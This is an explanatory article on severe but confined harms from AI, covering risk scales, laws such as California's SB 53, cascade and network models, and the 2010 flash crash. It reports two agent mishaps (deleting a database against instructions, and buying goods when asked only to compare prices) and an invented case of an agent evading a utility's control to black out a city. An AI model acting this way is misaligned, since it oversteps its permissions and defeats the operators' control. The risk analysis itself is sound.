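# Severe but regionally confined harms from AI systems and the features that limit their spread

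## What makes a harm severe but confined

A severe but confined harm does great damage, but its direct effects stay within one region, one sector of the economy or one group of connected systems. Examples include a week without electricity in one city, a crash in one market and a halt in one country's air traffic. Artificial intelligence (AI) could cause such an event or make it worse. These harms are larger than everyday AI incidents, such as an online purchase that nobody approved, and smaller than global catastrophes, which leave no unharmed region to send help. Most of the best-documented cases did not involve AI, but they are still useful evidence because a failure can spread through a power line or a stock exchange in much the same way whatever started it.

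The definition counts only direct effects because almost any large disaster has some distant consequence, such as an insurer abroad paying out or a factory elsewhere waiting for a part. If those consequences counted, hardly any harm would be confined. A confined harm can still cover a large area. If a software fault grounded every aircraft on a continent while trains, banks and hospitals kept running, the harm would be confined to one sector.

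### Scope and severity

Scope is how many people or places a harm affects, and severity is how badly it affects each of them. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts risks by scope into personal, local and global, and by severity, which he calls "intensity", into endurable and terminal. People can recover from an endurable harm or cope with it. A terminal harm kills its targets or permanently cripples them. Bostrom calls global terminal risks existential.

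Confined harms fall in the local row of the grid, and they can be terrible. Bostrom's example of a local terminal harm is a genocide that destroys a whole people. He also points out that one event can belong in different cells for different groups. A limited nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not end humanity's prospects, but it might be terminal for the cities it hit. Even harms he calls "endurable" can be severe, such as a world war fought with conventional weapons.

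The grid also explains why there is much more evidence about confined harms than existential ones. Bostrom argues that people learned to manage dangers such as industrial accidents and epidemics by trial and error, and that an existential disaster leaves no chance to try again. A confined disaster leaves survivors, records and unharmed neighbours, so engineers and regulators can study what stopped it.

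A harm's scope is separate from its duration. A later version of the grid added a row for harms that pass down the generations, and IEET's *A New Typology of Risks* objects that this mixes space with time. A heritable mutation may begin with one person and still pass to descendants indefinitely. The objection applies to confined harms too, since contamination can stay inside one district and last for decades. Scope also differs from "reach", the term Chin (2025) uses in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* for whether a harm falls on outsiders or only on those who took part in the activity. A city blackout is confined even though it affects many people who had no part in running the power system.

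### Three ways AI can enter

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has proposed common terms for AI accidents in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024). The paper includes harms from misuse, malfunction and the interaction of two or more AI systems. Chin's review of earlier risk classifications contains a similar division into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

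In misuse, a user intends harm and the AI system does what the user asks, such as looking for weaknesses in a utility's computer network. In a malfunction, the system fails at its task or departs from its instructions, even if nobody intends damage. In an interaction, several systems may each work as their owners wish but together produce a harm that no investigator can trace to any one of them. Chin connects this with the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which minor failures in complex, tightly linked systems sometimes combine in ways that no designer foresaw.

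All three routes become more dangerous when AI can act as well as answer. A language model by itself only returns text. An AI agent is a model that other software runs in a loop. The model reads the task and chooses an action, a tool such as a web browser, payment service or company database carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses again. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes two harms caused by agents, both small and easy to stop. One agent deleted an entire database although its instructions forbade any changes. The other, OpenAI's Operator, bought goods for a user who had asked it only to find the cheapest option.

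To cause a blackout, an agent would have to affect physical equipment, generally through a control system. Control systems, also called operational technology, are the computers that operate pumps, breakers and turbines. A sensor measures something such as voltage or pressure, and a controller compares the reading with a target and sends a command to open a valve or trip a breaker. Human operators watch the readings and can usually step in. Stix and colleagues distinguish the means an AI system has of affecting the world from its permission to use them. For example, an AI program that forecasts electricity demand but cannot send commands can do damage only if a person or another program acts on a bad forecast, while an agent with authority to switch equipment could do damage directly.

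### Four scales of severity

*Catalyzing Crisis*, a 2024 report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), ranks crises by the response they demand from the state. An emergency calls for local crisis management, and a disaster calls for regional crisis management. A catastrophe needs the highest levels of state response. Its effects are at first unmanageable or mismanaged, and it causes large losses of life or economic vitality. Existential risks threaten to overwhelm every state. This ranking's weakness is that it depends on the government as well as on the event. A flood that one country handles as a disaster may be a catastrophe in a country with worse emergency services.

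The OECD's scheme also classifies harms by whether people can cope with them. Perset and Aranda call an event an AI incident if AI leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The incident is serious if somebody dies or if one of the other harms reaches a serious level. It becomes an AI disaster when it disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope "using its own resources". They add that a disaster's effects can be "immediate and localised". This is the only one of the four scales that expressly allows for a local disaster, and its test is a reasonable minimum standard for calling a harm "severe". A confined disaster strains the resources of the place it strikes but leaves other places with resources to spare.

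MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, grades the severity of harm by the amount of damage. It defined five levels for a survey in which experts estimated how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause each level of harm between 2025 and 2030. The scale covers ten kinds of harm, three of which matter most for a blackout or a crash.

| Level | Physical harm | Infrastructure | Direct financial loss |
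|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | None to brief, local disruption | Under $10,000 |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | Moderate to significant local disruption | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | Widespread regional disruption to failure of critical services | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | Regional to national collapse | $100 million to $10 billion |
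| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | Continental to global collapse | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |

An event that does several kinds of harm gets the highest level that any of them reaches. The scale rates infrastructure damage mainly by the area affected, from local to global, but it rates deaths and financial losses by their totals, so 100,000 deaths get the same rating in one city as across a continent. It has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion.

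*The Loss of Control Playbook* deals only with cases in which people lose control of an AI system. Its "Deviation" category covers limited harm that is fairly easy to contain, like the two agent mishaps. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as harm can be, with human extinction as the main example.

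Stix and colleagues arrived at these categories by reading 130 works, in which they found 40 scenarios of lost control. Only 12 of the 40 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic cost. Eight of those came out as Bounded and four as Strict. To place a scenario on their graph, they turned its cost into a score:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The top of the scale, 100, is $550 trillion. The border between Deviation and Bounded is $1.4 billion, or a score of 62. Stix and colleagues based this border on a 2011 risk assessment led by the US Department of Homeland Security, which set the threshold for a national-level cyberattack on data at $1 billion. They adjusted that figure for inflation.

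A harm can be classed as "Bounded" without being confined. The Bounded range starts at $1.4 billion and extends almost to the end of humanity, at a cost nearly 400,000 times higher, and Stix and colleagues say that most of the scenarios in it look like global catastrophes. The graph plots severity against persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. But both values come from the same cost estimate, so the graph cannot show a harm that is severe but easy to interrupt, or mild but hard to interrupt. The least costly of the 12 scenarios comes to about $30 billion, so the graph has no examples between $1.4 billion and $30 billion, where many city-sized disasters would fall.

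### Legal thresholds

California's Senate Bill 53 regulates developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's note, gives January 1, 2026, as the date it took effect. The statute's text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to either of two outcomes in a single incident:

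- death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user. The definition doesn't require the victims to be spread over a wide area, so fifty-one deaths in one neighbourhood would qualify. Chin, by contrast, gives "several million fatalities" as an example of catastrophe, so the same word covers events that differ in size by a factor of tens of thousands.

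The statute has a second term, "critical safety incident", for events that have already happened. It includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and any loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, with no minimum number of victims. Developers must report such incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

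New York has moved towards the Californian model. Its legislature repealed the 2025 text of its frontier-AI law and replaced it with a new article, as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows. The bill's new definition of catastrophic risk opens in almost the same words as California's. Both laws also use the same revenue test for large developers, more than $500 million a year, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Enforcement starts in January 2027.

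The European Union's AI Act has two relevant terms, "serious incident" and "systemic risk". Perset and Aranda aligned their definition of a serious AI incident with the first term, as then proposed for the Act. Under that wording, one death is enough, as is a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. "Irreversible" fits blackouts poorly, because power is nearly always restored. "Systemic risk" applies to the most capable general-purpose models. Stix and colleagues report that, under the Act's accompanying code of practice, such a risk must have a significant effect on the EU's market. Unlike California's definition, the code also requires that the effect be able to spread widely along the chain of firms that build on a model and use it.

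### One blackout on every scale

In an invented case, a utility lets an agent built on a frontier model manage part of its network. The agent evades the utility's control and cuts power to a city of one million people. Operators need a week to remove the agent and restore power. Sixty people die. The cost is $3 billion, of which $400 million is property damage and the rest is lost business. Neighbouring grids keep running, and the regional government leads the response with outside help.

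| Scale | Classification | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Local and endurable, though terminal for the 60 dead | The city recovers |
| CNAS | Disaster | The response is regional |
| Perset and Aranda | Serious AI incident and AI disaster | Deaths, and a city that needs outside help |
| MIT FutureTech | Severe, level 4 of 5 | The $3 billion loss; 60 deaths alone would be level 3 |
| Stix and colleagues | Bounded loss of control, score 64 | Cost above $1.4 billion, and a week to contain |
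| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident, over the catastrophic threshold | More than 50 deaths after the model evaded control |
| EU "serious incident", as proposed | Met | At least one death |
| EU "systemic risk" | Doubtful | Little effect beyond the city |

A blackout in a single city can count as a disaster, a severe event and a catastrophe in the legal sense without meeting the EU's definition of systemic risk. That could change if the same model also managed networks in other cities, because the EU term describes what a model could do across the market, and one blackout might be evidence of that.

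Several of the other entries would change with the cause. If criminals had directed the model at every step, people would never have lost control of it, so the *Playbook*'s categories would not apply. California's clause on cyberattacks would probably not apply either, since it requires the absence of meaningful human oversight. If several small forecasting programs from different companies had instead reacted to one another and misled the operators, the Californian definitions would not cover the event, because none of the programs would be a frontier model. The OECD and MIT classifications would not change in either case.

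Cost matters as much. If the week had cost $1 billion, the event would count as a Deviation under the *Playbook*'s threshold, despite its 60 deaths. The 2011 assessment behind that threshold used a much lower one, $100 million, for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, which seems a better fit for a power grid. California's dollar test counts only property damage or loss, so only $400 million of the $3 billion clearly qualifies, but the death toll alone is enough to meet the state's threshold.

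If the same fault blacked out ten such cities, the total would be 600 deaths and $30 billion in losses. Each resident would be no worse off than in the one-city case, so scope would grow tenfold while severity stayed the same. The event would still be Severe on the MIT scale, because 600 deaths fall in the same level as the earlier $3 billion loss and $30 billion falls in the gap between bands. It would probably become a catastrophe on the CNAS scale, since ten cities would need the same generators and repair crews in the same week.

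## Why some failures spread and others stop

Whether a harm stays confined depends on how it spreads, and small changes in a system can make a large difference to how far it gets. For example, a blackout can reach ten cities because each failing grid overloads the next, or because all ten grids run the same faulty software. Engineers may save most of the cities from an overload by cutting the lines between them, but this doesn't help if the software is at fault.

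### What a confined harm lacks

Researchers who study global catastrophes have had to explain why most disasters never become one, and their explanations apply to confined harms too. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of defence. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from happening. Response keeps it from growing to a global scale once it has begun. Resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everybody, for example because some people live in isolated places or have several years of stored food. A danger must get through all three layers to cause extinction, so the probability of extinction is a product:

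p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the danger gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that such a catastrophe becomes global, and e is the probability that the global catastrophe ends in extinction.

The probability of a confined catastrophe is c × (1 − g), where c is the probability that a catastrophe gets past prevention and g is the probability that response then fails to stop it from becoming global. Strictly, this counts every catastrophe short of the global scale, including some that cover several regions or sectors. If c and g are both 10%, the probability is 9% for a confined catastrophe and 1% for a global one. Halving c through better prevention would halve both figures. Halving g through better response would cut the global figure to 0.5% but raise the confined figure to 9.5%, because some catastrophes that would have become global would stop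 early. A slight rise in confined catastrophes is therefore compatible with better containment.

How much a response can achieve depends on how the damage grows. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call a risk "large" if the damage is already enormous when people can first react, as after an asteroid strike. "Leverage" risks grow in a few big steps. Their example is the 2011 tsunami that set off the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident, and they suspect that leverage is most common in technical and social systems designed to concentrate control. "Cascading" risks, such as epidemics, grow in many moderate steps, which gives people more chances to intervene. If one AI agent had authority over every substation in a region, a single fault could grow in a few big steps, while many separate agents reacting to one another would be more likely to produce a cascade.

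*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) divides a global catastrophe into three parts, which are a critical system that fails, a mechanism that spreads the failure around the world, and a human failure to prevent or limit the damage. For example, if people lack the technology to deflect a large asteroid, its impact spreads dust through the atmosphere, which blocks the sun and makes the food system fail. A regional crop failure also damages a critical system, but it falls far short of a global catastrophe because it has no way to spread. Avin and colleagues also describe Fukushima as a local disaster, although human failures contributed to it, including giving the same authorities the job of both supervising and promoting Japan's nuclear industry.

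Their classification has three groups of spread mechanism:

- natural processes that work on a global scale, such as winds that carry dust
- replicators, which make copies of themselves, such as viruses, computer worms and some ideas
- human-made networks, such as air travel and the internet

These mechanisms can combine. A virus spreads much faster when infected people travel through a network of airports than when they travel on foot, and a computer worm can carry an attack through digital networks into utilities and health services.

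A harm can stay confined because no route leads out of the place where it starts, or because something stops it on the way. Avin and colleagues' classification helps identify the routes, and the response layer in Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' framework covers ways to stop the spread. The difference matters when people use past accidents as evidence. If a grid has no connection to its neighbours, twenty years of local blackouts provide very little evidence about whether its operators could contain a blackout after somebody built a line across the border.

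### How a cascade grows

A cascade is a sequence in which the failure of one part causes other parts to fail. Its spread rate, R, is the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. If R is 0.8, the first failure causes 0.8 others on average, those cause 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 more, and each later round is smaller still. The expected total, including the first failure, is:

total = 1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

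Each of the R failures in the second round starts a cascade with the same expected size as the original, so total = 1 + R × total. Solving for the total gives the short form, 1/(1 − R).

The expected total is 5 failures for R = 0.8, 20 for R = 0.95 and 100 for R = 0.99. When R is near 1, small changes have large effects. Operators might never notice a rise from 0.95 to 0.99 in their daily work, but it multiplies the expected total by five. Cutting R from 0.95 to 0.90 halves the total.

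The formula breaks down at R = 1. In *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, a study of connected power grids, Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011) explain that a cascade dies out if each failure causes fewer than one more on average, and may continue indefinitely if it causes more than one. If the average is exactly one, the cascade is "critical". Each round is then as large on average as the one before, so the expected total is infinite in an unlimited system.

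Even so, most cascades at R = 1 are small. If follow-on failures occur independently and at random (a Poisson distribution), about 37% of cascades stop after the first failure, 8% reach 100 failures and 0.8% reach 10,000. A cascade 100 times as large is only ten times as rare, so the worst event on record is a poor guide to the worst possible one.

Even when R is above 1, a cascade can stop by chance. At R = 1.1, the same assumption gives the cascade an 82% chance of stopping by itself, so a run of small incidents doesn't prove that R is below 1.

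The formula assumes an unlimited supply of parts, a constant R and branches that never meet. A real cascade eventually runs out of parts to break. R can also rise during an event, since each power line that fails may leave more load on the others. The assumption that branches never meet is less of a problem than it seems. Results from a more detailed version of this calculation by Brummitt and colleagues agreed well with their simulations on maps of two real grids in the south-eastern United States, even though those grids contain some loops.

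R doesn't measure how quickly failures spread, which can determine whether anybody is able to respond. If one failure occurs and the total doubles every hour, operators face 8 failures after three hours and 1,024 after ten. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend early detection, a short gap between detection and response, and plans that the cascade can't disable. Instructions stored only on a computer that needs mains power, for example, would be unavailable during a power cut. The researchers add that slowing a cascade helps only if some other measure can eventually stop it.

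Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also warn that some cascades may move too fast for any response, and expect that automation could create more large systems with no human in the loop. Their example is a set of very sudden price movements in stock markets. Johnson and colleagues attributed these to trading algorithms, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that a later analysis by Braun and colleagues found a single large order behind most of them. An apparent fast cascade may therefore be one large shock, and lowering R would do little about that.

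### Crossing a boundary

The total number of failures doesn't show where they happen. Twenty failed substations in one region are a confined harm, but the same twenty spread over five countries are not. Suppose that each failure has a probability b of crossing a boundary, such as the edge of a region or sector, and that the crossings are independent. The chance that at least one of n failures crosses is:

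1 − (1 − b)ⁿ

A boundary that stops nine out of ten failures will probably still let a cascade of 20 through. If each failure independently has a 10% chance of crossing, the chance that at least one crosses is about 88%. If each has a 1% chance, it is about 18%.

These figures apply to a cascade of exactly 20 failures. If 20 is only the average, as it is when R = 0.95, many cascades will be much smaller and a few will be far larger. With random follow-on failures, the probability h that nothing crosses solves this equation:

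h = (1 − b) × e^(−R(1 − h))

The factor (1 − b) is the chance that the first failure doesn't cross, and the exponential is the chance that none of the cascades it starts crosses either. The chance of at least one crossing, 1 − h, is about 10% if b is 1% and 36% if b is 10%. The expected number of crossings is still 0.2 and 2, respectively, but they are concentrated in a few very large cascades. Anyone who plans for a typical cascade of 20 will therefore overestimate how often failures escape and underestimate how many escape at once.

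What happens on the far side of the boundary also matters. Suppose that every crossing adds a failure in a region that was still unharmed, and that this starts a new cascade of the same kind. The regions then have a spread rate of their own:

regional spread rate = b/(1 − R)

With R = 0.95 and b = 1%, the regional rate is 0.2, and the cascade reaches 1.25 regions on average. With b = 10%, the regional rate is 2, so the harm can keep spreading between regions. The threshold is a regional rate of 1, which occurs at b = 1 − R, or 5% in this example. If operators reduced R to 0.8 inside each region, up to 20% of failures could cross the boundary before the regional rate reached 1. Better control inside regions can therefore make up for a weaker boundary, and vice versa.

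### Failing together without spreading

Parts can also fail together because they share a defect, a supplier or an input, even if no part's failure causes another's. Engineers call this common-cause failure. The damage can then appear everywhere at once, even if every boundary between the parts holds.

If five regions each have a 1% chance of a major failure in a given year, and the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail in the same year is 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰. That is about once in ten billion years. If instead a tenth of each region's failures come from a cause that strikes all five together, that shared cause has a yearly probability of 0.001, so all five regions fail together about once in a thousand years.

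| Result for five regions | Independent failures | A tenth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given region fails | 1% | 1% |
| Expected number of regions that fail | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Chance that at least one region fails | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Chance that all five fail | 10⁻¹⁰ | About 10⁻³ |

The shared cause makes total failure ten million times as likely, but an inspector who looked at one region would find the same 1% chance of failure with or without it. The chance that at least one region fails is slightly lower with the shared cause, because the shared failures happen in the same year instead of different ones. Increasing the number of regions to ten lowers the probability of total failure to 10⁻²⁰ if they are independent, but it stays near 10⁻³ if they share the cause.

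A good safety record in each place is weak evidence that a harm will stay confined, because several utilities that rely on the same AI model could each fail rarely but still fail on the same day. In Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' terms, such an event resembles a large risk more than a cascading one, because much of the damage occurs before anyone can respond.

A shared cause can also start several cascades at once. With R = 0.8, five simultaneous failures lead to an expected total of 25.

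### Links that absorb and links that transmit

Links can carry help as well as damage, but the cascade formula counts only the damage. A grid that is short of power can import it, and a bank that suffers a loss can share it among many lenders. Whether more links make a system safer depends on the size of the shock, the spare capacity available and what the links carry.

Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, modeled how defaults spread among banks that lend to one another. Each bank earns a return, a, and must pay an amount, v, to senior creditors such as depositors, workers and the tax authorities before it repays other banks, so in a normal year it has a − v to spare. If a shock cuts one bank's return so much that it can't repay its lenders in full, they may default on their own lenders, and so on.

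When the shock is smaller than the spare funds of all n banks together, n × (a − v), the safest arrangement is a complete network, in which every bank borrows equally from all the others. The most fragile is a ring, in which each bank borrows from only one other. When the shock is larger, the complete network becomes as fragile as the ring, and a system of weakly connected groups is less fragile than either.

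An invented case with ten banks, each with $1 billion to spare, shows the trade-off. The threshold is $10 billion. Under the paper's assumptions, the number of banks that default is:

| Arrangement | After a $7.5 billion loss | After a $15 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ring of ten | 7 | 10 |
| Complete network of ten | 1 | 10 |
| Two separate groups of five, each complete | 5 | 5 |

In every arrangement, the bank that takes the $7.5 billion loss absorbs the first $1 billion itself. In the complete network, it passes the other $6.5 billion to nine lenders, which lose about $0.72 billion each and survive. In the ring, it passes the whole $6.5 billion to one bank, which passes on $5.5 billion, and so on until the eighth bank can absorb what remains. When the banks are split into separate groups of five, the group that takes the loss can absorb only $5 billion, so all five default. The $15 billion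 loss is more than even ten connected banks can absorb, so splitting them saves the five in the other group.

Separating the banks into groups increases the losses of senior creditors in the failing group. In the complete network, the ten banks' spare funds absorb $10 billion of the $15 billion loss, and senior creditors lose the other $5 billion. With two groups, only five banks' funds are available, so the senior creditors of those banks lose $10 billion. The harm is narrower in scope but more severe for those it reaches. Acemoglu and colleagues say weak connections protect other banks for the same reason, because more of the loss falls on the senior creditors of the distressed banks. They compare such systems to old-style unit banking, in which banks often had strong ties within a region and weak ties beyond it.

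These results hold when all banks lend the same total to other banks and owe them the same total, those debts are large and unsecured, the shock hits only one bank, and a bank that sells its investments early gets nothing for them. Even for shocks below the threshold, spreading debts more evenly doesn't always help. Acemoglu and colleagues give an example in which a bank that owes two neighbours equal amounts causes both to default. If it owed one slightly more than the other, only that one would default.

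Brummitt and colleagues model physical load instead of debt. Each node, such as a substation, can hold as many units of load as it has links. They drop units on the nodes at random. When a node fills up, it "topples" and sends one unit along each link, which may cause its neighbours to topple. A node with k links topples with probability 1/k when a unit arrives and then sends out k units, so the spread rate is exactly 1.

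A simulation of two networks of 2,000 nodes gave each node three links inside its own network and varied the probability p that a node also had a link to the other network. As p rose from 0.001 to about 0.075, the chance of a cascade that toppled more than half of a given network fell by about 70%. Beyond 0.075 it rose again. At about 0.075, each toppled node topples on average about 0.98 others in its own network and 0.02 in the other, which brings the local spread rate below 1. The other network can usually absorb the diverted load because most cascades are small. With too many links, the risk rises because load returns more easily and the two networks can hold more load in total.

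The best level of connection for one network differs from the best level for the pair. As Brummitt and colleagues added links between the networks, the largest cascades across both kept growing, mainly because the links added load. When they moved existing links instead, the largest combined cascades didn't grow significantly. The best level also depends on the size of the cascades to be prevented. Isolation was best for preventing the smallest ones, but it made the largest local ones more common. Brummitt and colleagues compare this with forest management, where putting out every small fire leaves more fuel for a huge one.

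Owners may also disagree about how many connections to build between their networks. When one network had three internal links per node and the other four, the best level of interconnection was about 0.05 for the first and 0.3 for the second. The network with less capacity suffered larger cascades from its neighbour, which would give its owner a reason to add capacity. Brummitt and colleagues suggest that this could lead to an arms race.

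The figure of 0.075 is unsuitable for designing a real grid, because it comes from artificial networks and the model ignores the physical laws that govern electric current. The general pattern is more trustworthy, because it held across different network sizes and numbers of links. On the maps of the two real grids, the largest cascades in one grid shrank as the number of connecting lines rose from 0 to 8 to 16. This supports the claim that a few links help, but 16 lines were too few to show the point at which more links do harm.

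A third kind of link, in which one system depends on another, does not help contain failures. For example, a power station may need a water supply for cooling, and a telephone exchange may need electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, studied networks that depend on each other. When nodes in one network fail, the nodes that depend on them in the other fail too, which can cause more failures in the first, and so on. The researchers solved their model with percolation theory, the mathematics of how a network breaks into pieces as it loses nodes.

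Buldyrev and colleagues found that when networks depend on each other, a broader spread in the number of links per node makes them more vulnerable to random failures. The opposite is normally true of single networks. A single network with a few highly connected hubs and many nodes with few links tends to survive random failures well, because they seldom hit a hub. A likely reason for the difference is that a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other, so its own many links no longer protect it.

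This result applies to random failures and to strict dependence, in which a node stops working when its supporting node fails. It doesn't cover load that a neighbour could absorb. In a follow-up, Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin found that weaker coupling makes the breakdown gradual (a second-order transition) rather than abrupt (a first-order one), which would give operators more warning.

The three studies disagree less than they seem to, because they describe links that affect failures differently. Debts and power lines can spread a loss across parts with spare capacity, but they become dangerous when the loss is too large or there are too many links. Dependence passes on the failure without spreading the loss. For example, a hospital whose only scheduling system runs on one provider's model has a dependence, while being able to switch to a second AI provider would give it a link that absorbs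 a failure.

### Features that contain failures

A containment feature is any property of a system that stops or slows a failure's spread after the failure has begun. The six features below appear throughout power grids, markets and transport. Each lowers the rate of spread, the chance that a failure crosses a boundary, or the share of failures with a common cause, and some affect more than one of these.

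| Feature | How it works | What it lowers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | Separate regions or sectors, as when operators split a grid into islands | Boundary crossing | They also keep out help |
| Diversity | Gives operators different software, suppliers or designs | Shared cause | Different products may contain the same component |
| Buffers | Absorb a shock with spare money, stock or generating capacity | R | A large enough shock exhausts them |
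| Delay | Leaves time to act before the next failure | R and boundary crossing | It helps only if somebody notices and acts |
| Automatic halts | Stop activity at a set limit, as a trading halt does | R | The activity may move elsewhere |
| Manual fallback | Lets people keep a service running without the failed system | R, and shared cause if the manual method doesn't use the same system | It needs enough trained staff |

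## How AI could manipulate or crash a market

In a market, trouble can spread through the price alone. A large sale lowers the price, and the lower price can lead other people and programs to sell. AI could make this worse by selling faster than people, learning strategies that distort prices, giving many traders the same advice, or producing false news for them to act on.

### Selling that triggers more selling

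Investors have several reasons to sell after prices fall. Some have placed a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell if the price drops to a set level. Others bought with borrowed money and must repay part of it when their holdings lose value. Some funds have rules requiring them to cut their holdings when prices become unstable.

Suppose bad news lowers a market by 2%, and each 1% fall prompts sales that cause a further 0.6% fall. Each round of selling sets off a smaller one, so the cascade formula applies, with percentage points of price in place of failed parts. Measured against the starting price, the total is:

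total fall = 2% ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 5%

If each 1% fall causes a further 0.9% instead, the total is 2% ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 20%.

The feedback figure depends on how much people sell after a fall and how much those sales lower the price. If a 1% fall prompts $600 million of sales, and each $1 billion of sales lowers the price by 1%, the figure is 0.6. If some buyers then withdraw, so that each $1 billion of sales lowers the price by 1.5%, the figure rises to 0.9. The total fall would increase from 5% to 20%, even though nobody had become more eager to sell.

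Automation can raise either part of the figure and also shortens the time between rounds. With feedback of 0.9, the market would be down about 14% after ten rounds of further selling. Exchanges and investors would have two working weeks to respond if each round took a day, but only ten minutes if each took a minute.

### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

The best-documented case of this feedback involved simple algorithms. On May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the event in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch published an edited text of the summary as *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

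Investors were already nervous about European government debt. The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The value of waiting orders to buy E-Minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m. Two minutes later, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against losses on shares it owned.

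The company used a program that aimed to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. In the previous 12 months, the company had made a sale at least as large using manual trading and algorithms that considered price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts in that earlier sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes on May 6.

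| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-Mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | It falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's automatic safeguard halts E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon begins to recover |
| About 2:51 | The program finishes selling |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

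High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very rapidly and hold little for long, bought many of the first contracts and built up a combined holding of about 3,300. They sold about 2,000 of those between 2:41 and 2:44. With too few long-term buyers, they began to trade the same contracts among themselves. In the 14 seconds before the halt, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The CFTC's *Remarks, Swap Execution Facility Conference* calls this "hot potato volume".

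The selling program sold faster in response to this extra volume. At its rate of 9%, it could sell another 900 contracts for every 10,000 that the fast traders traded among themselves. The program's designers had used volume as a guide to how much the market could absorb, but volume was rising while real demand was disappearing. By 2:45, waiting orders to buy totaled about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

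In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every E-Mini trade on that day and the three days before it. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how much each traded and how large a holding it built up. The 16 busiest middlemen, which they classed as high-frequency traders, never held more than about 4,000 contracts together. Even with the slower middlemen included, the combined holding never exceeded 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of the fund company's order.

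The high-frequency traders' buying and selling had the same statistical relationship to price changes during the crash as on the earlier days, which counts against the idea that the crash began because their programs suddenly changed behaviour. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these firms didn't cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants.

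The large order doesn't fully explain the crash either. The program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, and it sold the other 40,000 while prices were stabilizing and rising. The data company Nanex argued that the seller never submitted orders that would execute immediately, but Kirilenko and colleagues cite work by Menkveld and Yueshen that found half of its sell orders were of this type. The best explanation is that the program sold a large amount quickly when there were very few buyers, and other traders' reactions then left even fewer.

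Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, spread the fall from futures to shares. They bought cheap E-Minis and sold the matching shares or funds. This helped the futures market absorb the sale, but it put the same selling pressure on the stock market.

The worst prices appeared in individual shares after the E-Mini had begun to recover. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell used programs that automatically paused trading after sharp price moves. Each pause protected the firm that used it, but so many firms withdrew that some shares had almost no buyers left. Investors' stop-loss orders were then filled at whatever price was available, sometimes a penny. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from their levels a few minutes earlier. The exchanges and the industry's self-regulator later cancelled these trades.

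More than 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold at prices within 10% of their 2:40 price, and the main indices closed about 3% down for the day. The severe losses were therefore brief and limited to a small part of the market.

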